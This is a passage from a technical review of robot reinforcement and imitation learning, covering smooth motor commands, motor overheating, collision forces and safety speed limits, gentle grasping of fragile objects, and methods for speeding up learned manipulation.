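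Gears are damaged mainly when the torque reverses, because there is a small gap between their teeth. At each reversal, the driving tooth crosses the gap and strikes the opposite face. A single planned switch per movement is tolerable, but a policy that runs at 50 steps a second and alternates between extremes at every step produces 180,000 reversals an hour. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) warns that such rapid changes cause severe mechanical impacts and speed up wear, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) adds that they can greatly shorten the life of components. The robot trials in this section measured temperature, torque or jitter rather than wear, which takes far longer to show than heat.

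Sudden changes in torque also make a flexible arm vibrate. A jump in the torque command contains a wide range of frequencies, including the arm's natural frequencies, so the hand may still be shaking when it reaches its target.

Delay makes a bang-bang motion overshoot because it needs the motor's full braking power to stop on target even when braking starts on time. If the hand switches to braking 20 ms late, one step of a 50 Hz policy, it is moving at 3.36 m/s and stops 13 cm past the target, and no later command can prevent this. The smooth motion passes the midpoint at 1.58 m/s and could stop within 12.5 cm. It could coast for another 0.24 s, or about twelve steps, then brake at the limit and still stop on target.

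Seyde and colleagues tested bang-bang policies (those that use only the two extreme motor commands) with delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings and found them about as robust as Gaussian policies. They suggest that the robot's inertia smooths out the jumps between extremes. However, their Gaussian policies were often close to bang-bang, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a truly smooth policy would have done.

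### Charging for changes in the command

The usual remedy is to subtract a charge from the reward whenever successive commands differ. A reward for a walking robot by Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, includes two such terms, each with a weight of 0.01:

- first difference: ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²
- second difference: ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖²

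Squaring the change in the command penalises one large jump more than many small ones that add up to it. If the command runs from −1 to 1, a full reversal in one step gives a penalty of 4 before weighting, while the same reversal spread evenly over ten steps gives 0.4. A penalty on the second difference is zero during a steady ramp and applies only when the slope changes.

Different penalties in the reward suppress different kinds of shaking. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained drones with penalties on command size, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and removed each one in turn. Without the penalty on command size, the commanded turning rate showed large, fast oscillations. Removing the acceleration penalty produced large, slow oscillations, and removing the jerk penalty produced small, fast ones.

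*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes two weaknesses of using reward penalties to encourage smooth motion. The policy must find smooth behaviour through random exploration before the penalty can reinforce it. Someone must also balance the penalty against the task by hand, a problem common to setting reward weights in general.

Smoothness regularisation adds the penalty to the loss that trains the network, so the algorithm can calculate directly which parameter changes would make the output smoother, rather than searching for them at random. A temporal version penalises differences between the network's commands at successive states. A spatial version penalises differences between its commands at a state and at slightly altered copies of that state, so that sensor noise doesn't make the command jump.

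Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the temporal penalty is enough. The penalty pulls the command at each state towards the command at the next state, so it also pulls together the commands at any two states that can lead to the same next state. They prove that the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the temporal penalty. This helps against sensor noise only if similar states tend to share next states, which they tested separately.

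CATS raises the penalty for jerky commands steadily from zero during training, so that the policy can find rewarding behaviour before it has to be smooth. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, CATS cut the high-frequency content of the commands by 63.2% on average. The gradual increase mattered in the hardest case, a four-legged "ant" trained with SAC. The average return was 3,656 with no penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with the gradual increase.

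These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Ahn and colleagues chose the smoothest setting whose return stayed close to that of the unregularised policy, which guarded against a large loss of return. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) varied the strength of their own method on a version of the same ant, which earns its reward mainly by moving fast, and found that stronger smoothing lowered its score.

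The benefit is easier to see on real robots. Ahn and colleagues ran policies on a Franka arm that had to reach a point and stay within 10 cm of it for one second. The unregularised policy succeeded in every simulated attempt but in only 3 of 36 real ones, because the arm kept oscillating around the target. CATS succeeded in 26 of 36, and CAPS, an older method with both temporal and spatial penalties, in 18. In a second task, where the arm only had to put down a cube, the unregularised policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, CATS in 5 and CAPS in 6, but there were too few attempts to distinguish them. The study tested a single policy per method on each task.

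Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their regularisation method on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose standard reward already contained smoothness terms. Over ten trials, the method reduced joint torques, mechanical work and vertical jolts of the body, while the robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell under the ordinary policy but stayed upright under the regularised one.

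An engineer can also leave the policy unchanged and pass its commands through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes before they reach the motors. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* notes that this significantly weakens the robot's response to a push. A simple filter that removes changes faster than about 5 Hz also delays commands by roughly 30 ms, which is longer than the delay that sent the hand 13 cm past its target. However, a policy trained with the filter in place can learn to act earlier.

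### Smooth commands can still overheat a motor

None of these methods necessarily limits heat, because a motor can heat up while holding a large torque even if the command never changes. Qian and colleagues tested a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, walking at 1 m/s with a 3 kg load. When the policy was trained without a temperature term in the reward, a knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about 7 minutes. They then added a penalty that grows when a motor near 60 °C is still warming up. The robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery ran out, and every motor stayed below the threshold. The starting temperatures differed because the tests took place outdoors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in walking time.

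In simulation, the new policy held the body higher and changed the leg angles, so the same joint torque supported more weight. The forces on the ground stayed about the same.

Heat can build up much faster in a small joint. *Olaf* (2025), about a robot version of the animated snowman, reports that a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds under a policy trained without a thermal reward, and the experimenters stopped the test to save the motor. With the reward, the temperature rose far more slowly and the head followed its commands almost as accurately.

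Limiting motor heat can make a robot slower even when its motors are cool. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), one simulated policy tracked velocity very accurately but often exceeded the safe motor temperature. An alternative that accounted for heat responded slowly to new speed commands whether its motors were hot or cold. The paper proposes an additional policy that adjusts the first policy's commands to regulate motor temperature.

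A robot's total load is a poor guide to overheating, because one hot motor can stop the whole machine. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a learned policy with the manufacturer's controller outdoors. The manufacturer's controller drove the hip motors to their 85 °C limit. The learned policy produced a larger total load but spread it over more joints, and the hip motors did not overheat.

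*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) penalizes squared torque at the hip as a proxy for heat. It also penalizes squared torque at the knees and ankles, so that the load does not shift to those joints. It penalizes mechanical power as well, but with a quarter of the weight for running that it uses for walking.

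## How speed becomes damaging force on contact

Running the motors at full power heats and wears the robot. It also makes the hand hit obstacles at high speed, and the force of a collision is proportional to the hand's speed.

### Peak force from speed, mass and stiffness

Treat the contact as a spring of stiffness k, measured in newtons per metre of compression. A hand with moving mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½·m·v². The spring stops the hand once it has absorbed all of this energy, and a spring compressed by a force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

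F = v·√(m·k)

For a robot hand with a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, the square root of mass times stiffness is 400, so the force is 100 N at 0.25 m/s and 400 N at 1 m/s. At the midpoint of the fastest one-metre move, the hand would hit an obstacle with about 1,260 N. The smooth version of the move takes 50% longer and would hit with half that force.

The force peaks (π/2)·√(m/k) after contact begins, which here is 16 ms at any speed. A policy that runs at 50 steps a second sends a command every 20 ms, so the peak can pass before the next command. The policy therefore has to slow the hand before contact, which a speed-only reward discourages.

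The formula leaves out the motor. If the motor keeps pushing with a force P during the collision, the peak becomes

F = P + √(P² + v²·m·k)

A push of 40 N, enough to accelerate 4 kg at 10 m/s², raises the peak force from 100 to 148 N at 0.25 m/s and from 400 to 442 N at 1 m/s. A strong motor therefore increases the peak force proportionally more in slow contacts. Both formulas assume that the contact loses no energy and nothing breaks.

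### Effective mass and soft contact

The mass in the formula is the effective mass, which measures how strongly the arm resists a sudden change of speed at the contact point, in the direction of contact. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the contact force varies with the arm's pose and the direction of contact. A bent arm folds easily when something pushes its hand sideways, but an outstretched arm pushed along its length can hardly fold, so its hand behaves as if it were much heavier.

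Gearboxes also add effective mass because they multiply the inertia of the motor's rotor by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds 4 kg at a hand half a metre from the joint. The same rotor adds only 40 g behind a 10:1 gearbox.

If the struck object can move, the formula uses the reduced mass μ = 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the robot and the object. For a 4 kg hand and a 200 g glass standing free on a table, μ is 0.19 kg. If the same glass is held against a wall, it can't move away, so μ is the full 4 kg.

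Padding lowers the stiffness of the contact. The pad and the original contact act as two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of 1/(1/k₁ + 1/k₂), so adding a 10,000 N/m pad to a 40,000 N/m contact reduces the stiffness to 8,000 N/m. At 1 m/s the pad has to compress by 18 mm. A pad too thin to compress that far would bottom out, and the force would rise sharply.

A spring in the joint lowers the effective mass in a collision. The arm can stop while the rotor behind the gearbox is still turning, so the rotor adds little to the first peak in contact force.

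| Contact | Effective mass | Stiffness | Peak force at 0.25 m/s | Peak force at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, fixed surface | 4 kg | 40,000 N/m | 100 N | 400 N |
| Same surface with padding | 4 kg | 8,000 N/m | 45 N | 179 N |
| Joint spring that isolates half the mass | 2 kg | 40,000 N/m | 71 N | 283 N |
| Free-standing 200 g glass | 0.19 kg | 40,000 N/m | 22 N | 87 N |

Softness makes positioning less accurate, however. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) varied the stiffness of two conventional arm controllers in simulation. With stiffer settings, the arm followed the planned path more closely in free space but pressed harder on surfaces.

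### Speed limits for robots near people

Robot safety standards use the same relation to work out how fast a robot may move near a person. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets a maximum permissible force for each region of the body. As *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) explains, it combines that force with the stiffness of the body region and the effective masses of the person and robot to get a speed limit:

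v_max = F_max/√(μ·k)

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with two commercial robot arms and applies a limit of 280 N for brief contact. With the mass of 4 kg and stiffness of 40,000 N/m used above, this limit allows a speed of up to 0.7 m/s against a body part that cannot move. If the body part can move away and has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the maximum speed rises to 1.9 m/s. For padded robots in the measurements, the formula was generally more accurate when it included the stiffness and thickness of the padding.

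If the robot traps a body part against something, the limit drops to 140 N after half a second. By then the collision is over and the force comes from the motor, so a slow approach is not enough to protect a trapped hand.

The weakest part of the calculation is the robot's effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 takes to be half the mass of its moving parts when it carries no load. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, this can greatly overestimate the effective mass, making the speed limit too strict. But according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the same rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 lets heavy robots exceed the force limits. Both can be right, because a fixed fraction of the robot's mass doesn't account for pose or direction.

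The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, also includes material from ISO/TS 15066. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* page, which reproduces the foreword and contents of ISO 10218-2, lists the annex on contact limits as "informative", meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. The annex on safe separation distances is normative, or binding.

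The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots used by the public, so it would not apply to a robot that washes glasses in someone's kitchen.

These limits are meant to protect people, and many objects break at far lower forces. To keep the peak force below 3 N with a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, the hand would have to touch the object at a speed slower than 7.5 mm/s. Moving that slowly all the time would be impractical, so the robot has to learn when to slow down.

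### Huang and colleagues' gentle hand

In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) noted that policies trained only to maximise reward often move fast and hit hard, with bang-bang motor commands that switch between extremes. The researchers, from DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to use the reward to teach a robot to be gentle during training as well as afterwards.

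They considered capping the motors' torque but rejected the idea because hammering a nail or turning a lever takes a brief high force. The cap would have to allow that force, and the robot could then use it throughout the rest of its motion. Capping the total force or impact over a task would require the engineer to know in advance the minimum the task needs. *FORGE (2024)*, a later work on assembly, faced the same difficulty. It gives a policy a maximum allowable contact force, and it includes a snap-fit connector that takes 15 N to insert.

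Huang and colleagues instead penalized impact, which they defined as the rise in sensed force from one time step to the next:

impact = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

By this definition, a robot that builds up to a 20 N push over several seconds is gentler than one that reaches 20 N in a fraction of a second. The penalty, summed over the fingertips, is

penalty = −Σ (1 − a)·impact, with a = 1/(1 + e^(2·(impact − 2)))

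The acceptability factor, a, is close to 1 for impacts well below 2 N and close to 0 for impacts well above it. The penalty is therefore almost zero for small impacts and nearly the full value of the impact for large ones. It is 0.12 for a rise of 1 N, 1 for a rise of 2 N, and 4.99 for a rise of 5 N.

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and is prone to wear because its 20 motors pull on tendons. Its policy ran 20 times a second and received joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings, but no camera images. In simulation, a touch sensor on each fingertip measured force. On the real hand, Huang and colleagues used pressure-sensitive fingertips and scaled the readings to match the simulated range.

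In the first task, the hand earned a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 N, which ended the episode. With only this reward, the simulated hand learned the task quickly but pressed with high impact. Adding the impact penalty taught it to avoid touching anything.

Under this reward, pressing gently was better than avoiding contact. If one finger raises its force from zero to 5 N in a single step, the total is 1 − 4.99 = −3.99. Raising it in five steps of 1 N, over a quarter of a second, incurs a penalty of about 0.60 and leaves a total of +0.40. Never touching the block gives 0. However, the hand encountered the penalty before it found the reward, as with Seyde and colleagues' penalties on motor commands.

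Huang and colleagues used a curiosity reward to keep the hand in contact with the block. One version rewarded the policy when a model predicted the hand's next state poorly. This encouraged unusual hand positions but little touching, and the hand didn't learn to press the block.

The version that worked was curious about the penalty itself. Five neural networks learned to predict the impact penalty, and the policy earned a reward when the actual penalty surprised them. When an impact occurred, the penalty and the curiosity reward together came to

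a′·surprise + (1 − a′)·penalty

The weight a′ is near 1 when the penalty is small and near 0 when the penalty is large. The hand could therefore gain from exploring light touches, while a hard knock still incurred nearly the full penalty. The hand learned to press the block gently, about as quickly as it had learned with the task reward alone. Setting a′ to tolerate larger penalties made the task easier to learn but raised the average impact.

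A second task used a "fragile" block that broke if the impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while pressing it with more than 5 N earned a reward of 5. Impact was the increase in force over one step, so the hand could exceed 5 N without breaking the block by pressing gradually.

The hand never learned this task with the task reward alone. It broke the block a few times and then treated all contact as bad, because the reward did not distinguish a gentle touch from a slightly harder one. The penalty did, and with curiosity about the penalty added, the hand learned to press the block without breaking it.

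Huang and colleagues repeated both tasks on the real hand, with 25,000 training steps and three runs per method. Curiosity about the penalty again worked best, while the penalty alone and curiosity about the hand's next state failed. The real block was a piece of foam with a force sensor. "Breaking" it meant crossing the 3 N threshold, so the results don't show how many objects would have been damaged.

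Huang and colleagues' penalty also hardly discourages slow squeezing, because it applies to rises in force. One finger that builds up to 20 N in 200 steps of 0.1 N could break an egg, but the total penalty is 0.44, less than for the five-step press to 5 N. They suggest penalizing total force in future work, and several newer methods penalize the amount of force or stress directly.

### How later policies stay in contact

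Ikemura, Dong and colleagues found the same avoidance of contact when they trained a robot to handle tofu. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they simulated the tofu as thousands of particles and calculated the stress at each one. The maximum stress best predicts damage but was too noisy to train on, while the average can miss a hard pinch at one corner. Their penalty therefore squares a blend of two measures:

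penalty ∝ −(0.8·σ_top + 0.2·σ_mean)²

Here σ_top is the median stress among the most stressed 10% of particles, and σ_mean is the average stress over all particles. The robot needs these values only during training, so afterwards it can work with a camera and no touch sensors.

With this penalty alone, the policy never picked up a cylinder of tofu. Adding 20 human demonstrations per task solved the problem. Ikemura and colleagues also tried training the policy on a rigid object before switching to soft tofu. They tested gentleness by having a real arm lift a foam block soaked in 21 g of water and measuring how much water it squeezed out, with ten trials per method.

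| Training | Simulated tofu picked up | Peak stress in successful attempts | Real foam picked up | Water squeezed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32.9 kPa | 100% | 41.9% |
| Stress penalty only | 0% | n/a | Not tested | Not tested |
| Penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17.8 kPa | 100% | 10.0% |
| Penalty, demonstrations and rigid object first | 98% | 16.9 kPa | 90% | 21.7% |
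| Imitating the demonstrations only | 44% | 13.4 kPa | 40% | 9.5% |

Starting training with a rigid object made little difference to stress in simulation but more than doubled the water loss on the real foam. The policy may have learned a firmer grip by training first on an object it could not crush, although Ikemura and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The penalty alone did not always prevent contact. In a task that involved pushing the tofu to a target, adding the penalty lowered the policy's success rate from 83% to 72% without reducing the stress.

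Other training methods keep the robot in contact by rewarding some force. *HiFun* (2026) rewards each fingertip for pressing, up to a maximum force measured while a person guides the robot's hand through the task. Pressing harder than that brings no extra reward but also no penalty, so the cap does not stop a policy from squeezing too hard if doing so helps with the rest of the task. One of the rewards compared in *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) has the same limitation. Another, adapted from the HapticVLA method, penalizes excessive force, too little force while holding an object, slip, and three other signs of a poor grip.

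*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) trains a robot hand to match a commanded grip force, so both too much and too little force count as errors. This works when someone knows the right force, but the right force can change during a task. *PEARS* (2026) gives the example of picking a raspberry, which requires a light grip and enough pull to detach the fruit. If the robot crushes a berry, the system reduces the range of allowed grip force. If the berry stays on its stem, the system increases the range of allowed pulling force.

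A designer can also start with a loose force limit and tighten it as the robot improves. *DexTaG (2026)* ends a training episode when the force on the table exceeds a limit, which falls from 500 N at the start to 100 N after 10,000 training steps and 50 N after 20,000. The loose early limit lets an untrained robot knock the table and keep learning the task.

### Force readings and broken objects

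Experiments on gentle manipulation rarely count broken objects. Ikemura and colleagues counted a simulated pick-up as a success even if it damaged the tofu, and they did not repeat their trials with real tofu, to avoid wasting food. *Contact-Grounded Policy* (2026) includes an egg that shatters above a set force, but only in simulation.

*DexSkin* (Wistreich, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a soft touch-sensitive covering for robot fingers, gives one of the few direct counts of damaged objects. The researchers began with a policy that had learned from human demonstrations to pick up and move a blueberry. It had no sense of touch and usually crushed the berry. They then used reinforcement learning on the real robot to adjust the policy's commands, penalising pressure above a threshold, large adjustments and failed grasps. The robot practised on an artificial berry for 150 episodes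 and on real berries for another 30.

The original policy left 4 of 20 berries intact, and the trained policy left 12. Random adjustments left only 2 intact, so disturbing the original motion does not explain the improvement. The average pressure on real berries fell from 3.36 to 1.92 kPa. The trained policy still damaged 40% of the berries, and with only 20 trials, the true damage rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 64%.

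The robot was less likely to avoid contact here because its starting policy could already grasp berries and the reward penalized failed grasps. Wistreich and colleagues did not test the pressure penalty without these two safeguards, so their result does not show how much each one helped.

*MIM-VLA (2026)* also reports results on real fragile objects, though its policy learned from demonstrations of light grasps and not from a reward. The robot had to pick up an object, hold it for 10 seconds and release it undamaged. It succeeded in half of its attempts with breakable objects it had seen in training and in 6 of 20 attempts with a raw egg, which it had not seen. Dropping the object also counted as a failure, so the egg did not necessarily break in all 14 failed attempts.

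Researchers more often report force. Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy that adjusts an arm's joint targets during contact, with a penalty for force above a threshold. Like several of the methods above, theirs penalized too little force as well, which discouraged the arm from pulling away. In tests, the arm started directly above the hole and tried to insert a 12 mm peg with a tolerance of 0.02 mm. It succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 11 of 50 for a conventional controller that did not yield to contact. The average force fell from 18.9 to 7.4 N and the highest force from 54 to 34 N.

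The highest force was still more than three times the task's 10 N threshold, since a penalty discourages large forces but does not prevent them. The true peaks may have been higher, because Nguyen and colleagues estimated force from motor currents and removed spikes that lasted only one or two readings. This filter can remove sensor noise, but it may also hide brief impacts that can crack a brittle object.

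In these tests, the arm that used less force was also faster. With a looser tolerance of 0.1 mm, the trained arm took an average of 1.7 seconds to insert the peg from directly above the hole and pressed with an average force of 4.8 N, while the conventional arm took 6.8 seconds and pressed with 8.9 N. Pressing too hard can jam a peg against the rim of its hole, so gentler contact also saved time in this task.

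## What happens when learned manipulation is sped up

Many robot arms now learn by imitation rather than from a reward. People perform a task many times, either by steering the arm remotely or by moving a handheld gripper that records its path, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements, including their pace. People who steer an arm tend to move slowly to avoid mistakes, so the trained policy often moves the arm much more slowly than it could go, which is a drawback in a factory.

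Some of this slowness has little to do with the task. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two large collections of demonstrations. Within 2 to 4 cm of a grasp or release, arms that people steered remotely moved at 45% of their speed in open space, while handheld grippers moved at 67% of theirs. Remote operators seem to hesitate near objects more than the task requires. Some slowing is still necessary, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested what happens when the robot skips it.

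### The same path with new timing

Most of these policies output action chunks, which are short lists of future positions for the hand and gripper. The robot normally moves through these positions at the pace of the demonstrations. Retiming keeps the positions but changes when the robot reaches them.

Let q(s) be the joint angles at point s along the path, where s runs from 0 to 1. The function s(t) gives how far along the path the robot is at time t. Each joint's speed is the slope of its path, dq/ds, times the rate at which the robot moves along the path, ds/dt. Playing the whole path twice as fast therefore doubles every joint speed and quadruples every acceleration.

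A faster clock can also cause errors unrelated to the motors. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes two such errors in simulated arms. In one, the robot keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk, so the new chunk begins with motion the robot has already made. If the robot starts at the beginning of the chunk, it repeats that motion and overshoots. This error cut the success rate from 93.5% to 71%.

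The other error involves the gripper, whose fingers take 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to open or close however fast the arm moves. At double speed, the hand can be 40 mm ahead of its planned position by the time the fingers close, so the grasp slips. Chen's method returns the arm to normal speed while the fingers move. Without that rule, the success rate fell from 93.5% to 86%.

### RoboPace

Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPace*, published in October 2026, tested on a real robot how much of a movement can safely run at full speed. For each chunk, their program looks for the clock that minimises the duration T, subject to four conditions:

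- s(0) = 0 and s(T) = 1, and s never decreases
- |dqᵢ/dt| ≤ v_max,ᵢ and |d²qᵢ/dt²| ≤ a_max,ᵢ for every joint i
- hand speed ≤ v_contact wherever the program predicts contact
- the clock starts at the speed the robot is already moving, so that chunks join without a stop

A standard solver computes the timing while the robot runs, and the path still comes from a policy that learned from people. No policy is trained on this objective, so the experiment shows the effect of minimising time along a given path. A policy trained on a speed reward could also change the path, which could make the results better or worse.

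Without the limit on contact speed, this is the minimum-time problem from control theory for a fixed path. The fastest solution pushes the joints to their limits, which on this robot means their acceleration limits.

The program predicts contact in two ways. It calculates whether a hand will come within 8 cm of the other hand or 2 cm of the table. A small network also uses images from the camera on each wrist to estimate how many steps remain before the hand touches an object. The speed limit applies when the estimate is 20 steps or fewer, about two thirds of a second at the demonstrated pace. The limit is 0.02 m/s for most commands, which would keep the impact force to about 8 N for the 4 kg hand in the earlier examples.

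The robot had two arms with seven joints each. It received five commands: put a cup on a plate, put a pair of socks in a container, and carry out each of three phases of building a pyramid from three cups. With ten trials per command, every timing rule had 50 trials:

- Playing every chunk at 50 steps a second, instead of the demonstrated 30, succeeded 4 times.
- The fastest timing the joints allowed succeeded once.
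- Slow execution, at 10 steps a second, succeeded 22 times.
- The fastest timing with slowing near predicted contact succeeded 32 times.

On four of the five commands, successful trials took 45% to 59% as long when the robot slowed down near contact as when it moved slowly throughout. Most of the time saved came from moving faster through open space, where there was little need for care.

Shirasaka and colleagues also varied the contact speed limit in the second phase of the pyramid. At each speed, they tested six ways of blending one chunk into the next, with five trials for each, so the totals below cover 30 trials per speed.

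| Contact speed limit | Successes in 30 trials | Average time of successful trials, by blending method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 25 | 23–33 s |
| 0.02 m/s | 19 | 13–22 s |
| 0.04 m/s | 7 | 8–10 s |

A hand moving at 0.04 m/s is unlikely to break a cup. The extra failures probably came from nudging or misplacing cups, so slowing down near contact also helps with accuracy.

For safety, an operator stopped any trial that was about to end in a collision and recorded it as a failure. The experiment therefore shows how often the robot failed, but not how many of the 49 failures at the fastest timing would have broken something.

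The samples are also small. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 1 or 4 successes and 22, but it could explain much of the gap between 22 and 32. Shirasaka and colleagues ran all five commands with three blending methods and used the best as their main result. The other two methods succeeded 27 and 25 times. The safer conclusion is that slowing near contact was about as reliable as slow execution and usually took about half the time.

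The rule with one success came from an earlier method called RACE. Shirasaka and colleagues left out RACE's retraining of the policy on positions the arm had actually reached, so the original method might have done better. They used only one robot and one family of policies.

Even when it slowed near contact, the robot failed nine of ten attempts at the last phase of the pyramid. The camera network also classified a held object as continuing contact, so the arm stayed slow while carrying it, and putting away the socks took longer than at the demonstrated pace.

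### Deciding where to slow down

Other methods use different information to decide which parts of a movement need care. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) switches between two preset speeds, using the slower one where the demonstrated path is complex or the gripper is about to open or close. It also uses a stiffer controller than the one used for the demonstrations, so that the arm follows fast targets more closely. The system reached up to 4 times the demonstrated speed in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots. Its speed is limited because the robot must not finish one chunk of actions before the next is ready.

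A robot may need to move carefully along even a simple path because of what it is carrying. In *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an arm moved a tower of loose wooden blocks in a straight line. SAIL's rule labelled the whole movement as safe to speed up. DemoSpeedup, a method that slows down where the demonstrations leave little room for variation, kept switching between fast and slow. The tower fell apart with both methods.

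VOLT gives a video of each demonstration to a vision-language model, which marks the parts that need care. The system then speeds up the rest before training the policy. The model correctly marked the movement of a tower of blocks as a part to keep slow. A rule based only on approaching contact could miss this danger, because the blocks can fall without the hand touching anything new.

VOLT ran up to 2.57 times as fast as a policy trained on the original demonstrations, with similar success. In a plug-insertion task, average time fell from 46.1 to 19.3 seconds and the success rate rose from 53% to 63%. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues attribute such gains to the shorter sequence of decisions, which gives errors less chance to build up. But the labels depended on careful instructions, and the success rate dropped to 32% when the model received only a brief prompt and no examples.

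They also raised the speed until the arm could no longer follow its targets. Success fell by nearly 30% in both tasks they tried, but the average time barely improved, because the arm missed or knocked over cups and then had to correct its mistakes.

*RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also sets a separate speedup for each part of a demonstration. It divides the demonstration into short windows and calculates what detail the training data would lose if each window were sped up by a factor of 1.5 or 2. A language model receives these calculations with a description of the scene and the recorded motion. The model starts from a factor of 2 and chooses a lower one only if the lost detail seems to matter. On a real arm stacking cups, the average time fell from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, and the number of successes in 32 trials fell from 23 to 22.

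Moon and colleagues base the robot's pace on people who performed similar movements faster. Their network, the speed prior, predicts how fast a person would move along each 2 cm of a path from the path's shape, the wrist-camera images and the instruction. They used it to give remotely steered demonstrations the pace of handheld ones. This sped up the arm by a factor of 1.57 near a grasp or release but only 1.28 in open space.

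For three tasks on a real arm, they instead took the pace from the shortest quarter of each task's demonstrations. The arm then stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at each pace. A policy trained only on those shortest demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30 trials. Because the prior is learned from human demonstrations, it can't make a robot faster than the people who gave them.

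RoboPace saves time mainly in open space, while a larger share of the speed prior's time savings comes near grasps. Both teams stacked cups with the same type of gripper and the same base model, but the RoboPace robot had to slow to about 2 cm/s near contact, while the arm in Moon and colleagues' experiments worked at a human pace.

The controller may explain part of the difference. Moon and colleagues plan each movement within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and torque. The same policy, run at its original pace, folded a towel in 4 of 30 trials with an ordinary controller and in 29 of 30 with theirs. An arm that follows its path accurately can apparently approach objects faster, though the two teams used different robots and did not test this directly.

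### SpeedAug: reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing

In *SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the policy learns its speed through reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing otherwise, so only the discount factor makes finishing sooner worth more.

A failed attempt earns no reward, so training favors policies that succeed. But with discounting, a faster policy can still earn a higher return even if it fails more often, as in the earlier comparison of the careful and hasty policies.

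The starting policy provides another safeguard. Nam and colleagues first train it by imitation on demonstrations sped up by random factors, so it has already learned to do the task at many speeds. Reinforcement learning then reinforces the speeds that work and corrects movements that the speed-up spoiled. Success can stay high if the policy finds movements that are both fast and reliable, as it did in these experiments, but the reward alone does not guarantee this.

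In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, SpeedAug reached twice the original speed with 97% success after 9.3 million steps. Reaching the same point took 19 million steps when training started from the original demonstrations, and 31 million when it started from demonstrations that were each three times as fast as the originals. On a real pick-and-place task, SpeedAug completed 1.8 times as much work per unit of time after 16 minutes of practice, with no loss of success.

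Even the successful simulated run needed 16,000 failed attempts, and a real robot would drop many nuts over that many failures. The reward also doesn't depend on force, so an arm that slams a can into place earns as much as one that puts it down gently in the same time.

### Measuring speed together with success

Researchers often report the average time of successful trials, which leaves out the time lost to failures. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate "effective speedup". They add up the steps used in all trials, counting each failure as the full time limit, and divide the total by the number of successes. Effective speedup is this figure for the original policy divided by the same figure for the sped-up policy, so a value below 1 means that the sped-up policy takes longer per success.

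They ran 2,000 trials per method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Demonstrations used for training | Success rate | Average steps in successful trials | Effective speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.45% | 151.0 | 1.000 |
| All sped up by a factor of 2 | 84.55% | 94.2 | 1.053 |
| DemoSpeedup | 82.40% | 97.1 | 0.932 |
| VOLT | 78.95% | 87.3 | 0.889 |
| RePace | 92.45% | 96.0 | 1.257 |

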